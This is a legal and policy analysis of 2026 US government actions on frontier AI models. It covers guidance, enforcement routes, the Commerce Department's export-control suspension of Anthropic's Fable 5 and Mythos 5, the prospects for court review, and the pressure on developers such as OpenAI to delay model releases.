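Officials can add to the pressure by talking as if they already had the power to punish. In October they learned that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week, according to *Super Intelligence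 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its chair Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then said that the public wanted to know "we're requiring frontier labs" to address harms, although the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

The warning therefore probably created no new duty. But a company that sells to the government and may soon need an export licence from it has good reason to act as though it did.

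The government can also turn a promise into a duty through its purchase contracts. If the Pentagon will buy models only from developers that have had an external audit, the audit becomes a condition of the contract. A supplier that falsely certified that it had been audited could lose the contract, and under the False Claims Act might owe three times the government's losses. Such standards can also spread to other buyers. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of California, whose certification scheme for AI suppliers covers only sales to the state but can shape what other customers expect.

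Insurers could similarly require a developer that wants cover against claims from hacked customers to show that its controls meet the accord's standard, or charge it more if they don't. The insurance policy would bind the developer even though the accord would still bind nobody, and an insurer might refuse to pay if the developer had lied about its audits.

Non-binding guidance can also gain legal weight through negligence claims. Someone who suffers harm can win damages by showing that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts consider what others in the industry do, though they are not bound by it. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although hardly any other owner supplied them. Suppose a model breaks into a bank's systems, and its developer never had an outside audit. The bank's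 lawyers could point out that six leading companies had called such audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", even if the developer had not signed that statement. Ropes & Gray warned of a similar effect from the June executive order, saying that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care if enough companies join.

The bank would still have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the break-in. That could be very difficult when the accord does not specify what an auditor should test.

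Consumer-protection law applies most directly to broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a company can deceive customers by breaking a public promise. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a legal commentary on the promises Biden had obtained, argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. The FTC's best case would involve a plain falsehood. If a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor when it had not, the FTC would have little trouble identifying the deception, though it would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers. A promise to "aim" for a board meeting would give the FTC almost no basis for action.

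It is less clear whether the FTC would bring such a case. Holland & Knight (2026) describe an agency that has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about them. It would also have little case law to rely on, since TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) found that none of the FTC's consumer-protection cases on AI appeared to have produced a ruling on the merits. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting, so he helped to agree the deadlines that his agency might have to enforce. State attorneys general, who enforce similar state laws, would not need his approval to bring a case.

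The voluntary arrangement also creates a legal risk for the companies. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors are generally not free to agree on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The companies would have a much better defence if Congress required the standards by statute.

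### Is guidance good enough?

The usual argument for guidance is that it is quick. Officials finished the review framework about two months after the June order, while notice and comment on a major regulation often takes a year or more. By then the model that prompted the rule would be out of date. Anthropic had three successive Mythos models between April and November.

But guidance can be slow too. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how the law against deception applies to AI. The FTC published a draft on 1 July, almost four months late, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. And agencies can make binding rules quickly in an emergency, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets them skip the comment period when they have "good cause".

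Guidance is also easy to revise, which suits a field where a test of dangerous capabilities may be obsolete in six months. But a new administration can drop it just as easily. A lender that had set its loan officers' pay by the Labor Department's 2006 advice had to reconsider in 2010, when the department withdrew that advice. Binding orders can be dropped too. The FTC recently set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, without a petition from the company, which the law firm Mintz (2026) calls uncommon. A legislative rule is harder to undo because the agency must hold another comment period and give reasons that will hold up in court.

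Expertise is perhaps a better argument for guidance. The NSA knows things about cyberattacks that the public does not, and publishing its threshold for dangerous models might help attackers. Ropes & Gray objects that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the secret criteria. The NSA could hardly hold a useful public consultation on a classified test. But much of the framework need not be secret, such as how long a review lasts and what a developer can do if it disagrees with the result. The government could have asked for comments on those parts.

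Agencies can invite comments on guidance when the law does not require it, but they can also choose not to. The FTC invited comments on its draft policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) describes the statement as aimed at companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed goals. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* warns that the statement could substantially affect state AI laws even though it is guidance, so the comments could be valuable.

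The judges in the gas case saw value in policy statements. They reasoned that without one, the commission would have decided each case under a secret policy, and companies could not have planned ahead. This is a strong defence of guidance that the public can read, but it does not apply to the White House's framework, which the government has shown only to those it chooses.

They also held that courts should give a policy statement less deference than a regulation, because nobody had the chance to criticise it beforehand. This partly makes up for the missing comment period, but only if a case reaches court. A developer that follows the guidance has no reason to sue, and a hospital that loses access to a model as a result may want to sue but find that no agency has made a decision it can challenge.

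## When a statute authorises an access rule: the export-control order on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a binding order that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The department's right to demand this depends on authorisation, meaning a legislature's grant of power that covers the action taken. Without authorisation, an official has no right to close a company's service, even for good reasons.

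### What counts as authorisation

Congress seldom foresees everything a statute will have to cover. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the Environmental Protection Agency power over air pollutants without naming carbon dioxide, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that the term "air pollutant" was broad enough to include it. But in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the court held that the same act did not let the agency make power companies shift from coal to gas and renewables. Although the agency still had power over carbon dioxide, Congress had not authorised it to use that power in this way.

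Congress has never passed a statute on who may use AI models, but an existing statute may still authorise an access rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and a frontier model fits that description fairly easily. It is less clear whether someone abroad who types a question to a model on an American server has received an export.

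Until 2024, a court that found a statute ambiguous would usually accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now work out the best reading of a statute for themselves, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

Agencies that claim very large powers must also satisfy the major questions doctrine, which requires "clear congressional authorization" for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court is especially wary when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old statute. The court used the doctrine to stop the Biden administration from cancelling student loans under a power to "waive or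 modify" their terms.

The court's next big test of the doctrine was *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a challenge to tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. On 20 February 2026, the court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The six agreed that "regulate" does not normally include taxing, and that Congress grants tariff powers explicitly when it means to.

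The justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on it, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Roberts also rejected the government's argument that the doctrine does not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), but that was the view of three justices and does not bind lower courts.

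### Eighteen days under the order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter of 12 June to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It reached the company at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

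The ban on foreign nationals also covered companies incorporated abroad, but not US citizens or lawful permanent residents. A citizen in Ohio could legally have kept using Fable 5, but she and the Canadian biologist in Boston lost access when Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, so an export power ended domestic use as well.

Amazon's report on Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, but the Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious its findings were and what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said that the problem was grave and that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could do what the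 report described. It later tested eight other models, including some of its own much weaker ones, and found that they could.

Someone close to the company told Freifeld, a Reuters reporter, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. That does not contradict Sacks, since officials could have learned something new about the model after approving it. But it is a reason to give the company more than 90 minutes.

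On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. The Atlantic Council puts the eventual number of signatories above 100. Some of their firms had probably lost a tool they wanted to use, but the signatories were also better able than most people to judge whether the reported flaw gave attackers anything new.

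The government's evidence remains unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's model-testing office (S&P Global, 2026). Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's launch safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what evaluation justified an immediate worldwide ban, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

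Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, and only for some users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted after Anthropic had addressed the risks. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Lutnick's letter removed the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the more heavily filtered version, remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials worried mainly about unknown users, because Anthropic knew every organisation that had it.

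Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. His letter recorded the company's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations for the time being.

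Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a company suing over the order, so it was not neutral. But Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change", which could cover almost anything.

### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

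Most export controls work from a public list. A company looks up its product, finds the licence requirements for each destination and applies if it needs to. BIS can bypass the list immediately and in private by sending a company an "is informed" letter. In August 2022, for example, the Commerce Department used a letter to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and it published general rules that October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters usually concern particular customers and often come before public restrictions, and it calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

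Lutnick cited one provision from the department's regulations and one from the statute. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines both.

The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (15 C.F.R. 744.22), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Belarus. The users it covers are the intelligence branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little to gain by applying.

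This provision is useful to the government because it applies to any item subject to the export regulations, even if the item is not on the control list, and no list entry for AI models was in force. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Reddie says BIS does not enforce the entry for model weights.

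But the order went far beyond the countries in the regulation. Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere, but did not explain what those users would do with them. The order also covered people with no obvious connection to military intelligence, such as the Canadian biologist in Boston. The government could answer that the regulation also covers diversion, as when a Russian officer opens an account in Toronto under a false name. That might justify requiring a licence for customers whom Anthropic could not identify, but it does not explain well why the order barred Anthropic's own employees, whom the company knew well. It is also hard to describe a ban on every foreigner as a rule about specific exports.

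The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Here Congress did mention the tool that Lutnick used. The provision lets the department impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which clearly authorises an "is informed" letter.

However, it applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires several departments to identify emerging technologies together, through a process that must "include a notice and comment period" and consider the effect of controls on development in the United States. Commerce asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in November 2018, but a request for comments on a broad field does not identify a technology.

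Six days after the order, four House members, two from each party, raised this in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public process before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence supported the military-intelligence finding and whether other companies' models had the same capability.

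Kessler made the difficulty worse in July when he testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, because the usual review is for licence applications. That may be right for the military-intelligence regulation, but it doesn't help the department under the emerging-technology provision unless the departments had already identified these models or their general type.

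Congress also wrote an exception into the same provision. The department "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in a part of IEEPA that protects, among other things, the export of information and informational materials. There is a further dispute over whether an AI model's answers count as informational materials, which also affects the president's emergency powers.

### Is answering a question an export?

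Even if the two provisions covered Fable 5, they would give the department power only over exports and similar transfers. The statute's definition of an export includes sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second a deemed export. For example, if an engineer in Ohio shows controlled jet engine designs to an Indian colleague in the same building, the law treats this as an export to India.

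Part of the order fits this definition well, because a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can examine or copy the weights has access to the technology itself. Rozenshtein considers control of the weights the best fit with export law. He adds that it would have kept the model from some of the people who could fix the problem.

The fit is much worse for ordinary users. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question never sees the model's weights, source code or design. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the technology, and that potential access is not a release either. By this standard, the biologist in Boston did not receive Fable 5 by getting an answer from it.

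The Harvard Law Review gives two comparisons that support this reading:

- BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service and not as an export. A customer in Toronto who rents time on a powerful computer in Virginia uses the machine, but nobody has shipped it to Canada.
- The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. A company can let a foreign employee in the United States run a program without a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously work out some of the source code from the object code.

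The government would most likely answer both by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The government could argue that if enough answers can reproduce much of what a model does, providing answers amounts to releasing the technology.

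The distillation argument has some force when a laboratory collects millions of answers, but it does not show that a lawyer in Montreal receives the model's technology when Fable 5 summarises a contract for her. The object-code rule also counts against the argument, because BIS does not treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release. The argument would have been a much better basis for a narrower order that required licences for very heavy users or for companies linked to AI laboratories in China.

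Rozenshtein also proposes that a model's outputs may themselves be technology, which export regulations define to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Suppose a model gives a user in Moscow instructions for building a controlled surveillance device. An American engineer who emailed the same instructions would need a licence, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the requirement by having a model write them. The user plainly receives the output, so the government would not have to prove that anyone had released the weights.

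The theory probably works for some outputs, but almost everything Fable 5 writes, such as cover letters and meeting summaries, has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop dangerous outputs. The legal argument would then depend on disputed facts about those filters.

The order's wording also does not fit this theory. It required a licence for the two models without identifying any outputs, or any controlled items that the outputs might help someone build. The Harvard Law Review adds that outputs the model has not yet produced are at most potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

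Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exclude software a company has already made widely available to the public. That defence would have been awkward to combine with the argument about release, because if its users never received the model, Anthropic could not easily claim to have published it to them.

Lawyers disagreed about whether export law supported the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because export law has always covered intangible technology, and a cautious official stops a possible deemed export first and argues about the technical merits later. That is how an official should act if foreigners' use of the model was an export, but the argument does little to show that it was one. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)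 describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model. The legal text and BIS's past statements probably favour the critics on ordinary users and the government on employees who work with the weights.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce a clearer power over hosted technology. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026), the Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and punish violations. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the power would apply where use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The main target was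 Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres because they cannot buy them.

Critics of the order infer that existing law does not cover remote access, because 369 members would otherwise have had little need to vote for the Remote Access Security Act. Rozenshtein makes a version of this argument, and statements by the bill's own supporters support it. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which two weeks after the Fable 5 order was urging Congress to pass the bill, says that it closes a loophole, which is by definition something that present law does not cover.

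The government can reply that Congress often passes bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. A useful precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), in which a Chinese company argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to it over human-rights abuses, because a pending bill would have added that power. The judges rejected the argument because they thought the bill would settle the dispute and turn a discretionary power into a duty, and because a later bill was in any case no guide to what an earlier Congress had meant.

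So a court would probably give the vote little weight. BIS's long-held position that cloud services are not exports is better evidence for the critics, because it shows how the agency understood its own power before it wanted to use that power against Anthropic.

### What a court could have reviewed

The tariff ruling seems at first to help a challenger a great deal. In both cases the executive branch put an existing statute to a dramatic new use. Nobody had used IEEPA to impose a tariff between 1977 and 2025, or export controls to stop people using a hosted AI model before June 2026. The export-control order affected hundreds of millions of users, so a court could well have called it a major question.

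The Supreme Court, however, contrasted tariffs, which raise money, with IEEPA's other powers, such as blocking and prohibiting transactions. A licence requirement is a form of prohibition, and the 2018 statute is meant for prohibiting exports. A challenger would have had to rely on the meaning of "export" and "release", much as the importers relied on the meaning of "regulate", and could not have argued that Commerce had claimed an entirely different kind of power.

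*Loper Bright* would also have been of limited help to a challenger. Moloney (2025) observes that BIS relies heavily on broad statutory terms such as "national security". A judge who interprets these terms independently may still conclude that Congress meant to leave the decision to the agency.

Export law also makes court challenges harder, because the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption removes the duty to hold a comment period and the part of the Administrative Procedure Act under which courts normally set aside unlawful or badly reasoned agency decisions. The Supreme Court interpreted that part in *Loper Bright*.

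The exemption does not cover certain penalties, so Commerce must offer a formal hearing before it fines a company. Anthropic could therefore have gained better procedural protection by breaking the order and waiting for the department to punish it, but the threat of criminal prosecution made this very dangerous.

The remaining option is a narrow kind of lawsuit claiming that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their powers. *Changji Esquel* shows how hard it is to win. The company ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and the Commerce Department put it on a list of restricted foreign businesses over forced labour, which the company denied. It argued that the statute tied the list to dangers such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights. The court held that the company had to show that the department had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. It compared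 such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The company lost, largely because the statute lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry it out, unless some law forbids it.

That case came before *Loper Bright*, but the Supreme Court endorsed a similarly strict test afterwards, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), and repeated the football comparison. This would have weakened any argument that *Loper Bright* entitled someone challenging the Fable 5 order to a more generous test. A challenger could have pointed out that the court read the statute for itself in the tariff case, but would then have had to explain why the exemption in the export statute made no difference.

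Under the strict test, several of the best arguments against the order become much weaker:

- Lutnick's order went beyond the countries in the military-intelligence regulation, and arguably beyond BIS's own account of a release. The D.C. Circuit doubted that courts can review an agency's breach of its own regulations in this kind of case.
- Anthropic and the security experts disputed the evidence. The court held that this kind of review does not extend to weighing the facts or the quality of the agency's explanation.
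- The statute requires a comment period before the government identifies an emerging technology. This argument is more promising, because the duty comes from Congress and the exemption does not remove it. But the department could say that it relied on its other powers.
- The statute forbids emerging-technology controls on informational materials. This is the nearest thing to a clear prohibition, though it limits only that one provision, and the challenger would still have to show that a model's answers qualify.

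A company could also have argued that the order violated the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech, since the exemption does not bar constitutional claims. If the company had no such claim, Commerce could have won even if it was wrong about what counts as an export. Congress had limited the department's powers in the statute but had also made those limits unusually hard to enforce.

### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

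The administration might instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA looks attractive because it covers transactions as well as exports, so the government would not need to prove that a model's answers release any technology. The Treasury Department has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud-based services to Russia.

The president would first have to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, or rely on one already in force. The Harvard Law Review finds a 2019 emergency order on communications technology a poor fit, because the order was about imports and required officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. To ban foreign users worldwide, the government would have had to treat Canada and the United Kingdom as part of the threat.

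IEEPA also exempts informational materials, under a provision known as the Berman Amendment. It protects the export of books, films, news and similar material "regardless of format or medium", though not items that certain export controls already cover. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok. Much of what a chatbot writes resembles protected material more than a weapon. A ban on the whole model would cover both an essay on Roman history, which is clearly information, and a working program for breaking into a bank's computers, which is a harder case.

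The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, is mainly a way to make companies supply things. The president can require them to put defence orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Allocation can restrict foreign buyers. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to stop exporters from sending certain masks and medical gloves abroad without its approval.

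Masks were scarce, however, and American hospitals could not use the boxes that went abroad. Foreign customers do not use up Fable 5 in the same way. The government could argue that computing capacity is scarce, but that would support giving American users priority at busy times, not a ban based on hacking. The act also lets the president control the general civilian distribution of a material only with a finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence.

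President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the same act to make developers report on their most powerful models and their safety tests. That use is much closer to what Congress authorised, because the act includes a power to gather information. The act might support an order to tell the government about a model, or perhaps to supply it to the military, but it is a weak basis for ordering a developer to withhold a model from everyone else.

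### Why no court ruled

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued over the order in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, claiming that it threatened the company's existence, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. The company had built its product, which helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek to have it suspended in the meantime.

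MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion alleged breaches of the export statute, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption would probably have blocked the Administrative Procedure Act claim. Legion also made the argument about informational materials, which might have had a better chance.

Anthropic did not join the case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and it told reporters it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter. The company had more to lose from the order than Legion did, but it could also negotiate with the administration, and Legion had no part in those talks.

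Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Federal courts decide only live disputes, and Legion had its access back. Legion might have argued that the case should continue, because a defendant cannot normally end a case by stopping the challenged conduct if it remains free to resume it, and Lutnick had expressly kept that option. But Legion would have been paying lawyers to contest an order that no longer affected it. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

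Another developer that received such a letter would have much the same reasons to negotiate. The importers in the tariff case waited about a year for the Supreme Court's decision while the tariffs stayed in force, whereas the order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

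## When cooperation with government is voluntary, and when it is not

On 26 June 2026, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 because the White House had asked it to. No known order required the delay. Whether OpenAI agreed voluntarily depends on what would have happened if it had refused.

Cooperation is voluntary when a company can refuse and lose nothing except what the government was free to withhold anyway. So it matters both what refusal would cost and whether officials may lawfully impose that cost. Suppose an official wants a developer to delay a model by two weeks. She has several ways to go about it:

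- She can use persuasion, for instance by showing the developer evidence that hospitals have not yet patched a flaw that the model can exploit. If the developer goes ahead anyway, she does nothing.
- She can propose a bargain, offering something the developer has no right to, such as tests by NSA specialists. A developer that declines is no worse off than before.
- She can threaten to use a lawful power, for example by warning that the Commerce Department will require a licence to send the model's weights abroad.
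- She can threaten to use a power the government lacks, for example by warning that the department will stop the company from serving Americans.

A developer acts voluntarily when it is persuaded or accepts a bargain, but not when it gives in to a lawful threat. Even then it has little to complain about, like a restaurant that cleans its kitchen because an inspector could close it. A threat to use a power the government lacks is much worse, because officials can use it to get something the law does not let them demand.

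A threat to use a lawful power can still be unlawful. For example, an inspector who can lawfully close a dirty kitchen may not threaten to close it because the owner has put up a political poster. Often nobody knows whether a power is lawful, and a doubtful power can frighten a company almost as much as a clear one. The Commerce Department may have lacked the power to close Fable 5 to ordinary foreign users, but Anthropic would have needed months in court to find out.

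### Testing agreements that companies could ignore

Earlier agreements to let governments test models were much closer to voluntary. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to do this. Most of the big developers had still not given the institute early access by the following April, according to Politico, and the only consequence for them was some bad press.

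In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute's American counterpart, which later became CAISI, to share major models before and after release. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that autumn and published their findings. The developers got skilled outside testing and some credit for being responsible. Neither institute had the power to delay a release.

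Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026, but such agreements may now be harder to decline because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which a month later barred foreigners from using Fable 5. The public also learns less from these agreements. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

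### What section 3 of the June order provides

Executive Order 14409 offered developers a new arrangement, with the NSA at its centre. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set it up. In the Federal Register text it works like this:

1. The government develops a classified process for testing how good models are at cyberattacks and similar work, and sets a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models pass it and so count as covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
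2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and no provision deals with the public. Many news reports, including O'Brien's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described the period as a wait before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order also leaves "trusted partner" undefined and sets no limit on how long early access may last.

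If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, then on the newspapers' reading of the order, anyone could be using it by 31 March. Under the order's text, perhaps 50 chosen companies could start using it on that date, and the public might get it in April, in December or never. The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long these companies have the model before the public does, so a developer in a hurry could presumably keep that period to a day.

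The order does not penalise a developer that declines to take part. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one had a 90-day period. A mandatory review would have needed a statute, as Just Security points out, and the order cites none. On paper, section 3 is therefore a voluntary exchange. If refusing has consequences, they have to come from some other power, such as export controls or government purchasing.

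### The framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration refused to disclose the framework's contents, which companies had seen it or when they would start using it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not even know which models it covered.

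Most of what the public has heard about the framework's contents comes from three anonymous sources who spoke to Axios. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises their account. The government reviews only closed models, whose developers keep the weights, and examines them in secure environments. During the 30-day review, the developer's own employees face limits on using the new model. Both the tests and the framework are classified.

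If the leak is accurate, a developer that joins gives up full use of its newest model for a month. That would be a serious loss, because developers use their newest models to write code and do research. A company that accepted it must have expected something valuable in return or feared something worse.

The exemption for open models is odd from a security point of view. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would be most useful for open models. One possible reason for the exemption is that the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers would not submit them to the NSA. Blaze Media infers that the government strongly encourages closed developers to comply, since an exemption would otherwise have little value. That is plausible, but the officials may only have meant that they did not want to review open models.

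A coalition from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read it but officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that does not know the terms can hardly agree to them voluntarily, although it can still decline.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

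The request to OpenAI came before the framework existed, so it had no agreed terms to follow. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI's own safety rules had not required a delay. The company had found that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold.

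O'Brien reports that Altman discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the Wednesday before it. Twelve days before that discussion, Lutnick had signed the letter that closed Fable 5. Nobody has reported that he threatened to send OpenAI a similar letter, and he probably didn't need to. OpenAI was also exploring a stock-market listing, so a sudden worldwide shutdown of its newest product would have been especially damaging.

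Some evidence points the other way, towards voluntary cooperation. OpenAI acknowledged that the model might have unforeseen risks, particularly in combination with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Officials may have persuaded it that a short delay was sensible. OpenAI also described less government control than the press did. O'Brien writes that only customers approved by the administration could use the model, whereas OpenAI's announcement said that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which it could have done without giving the government a veto.

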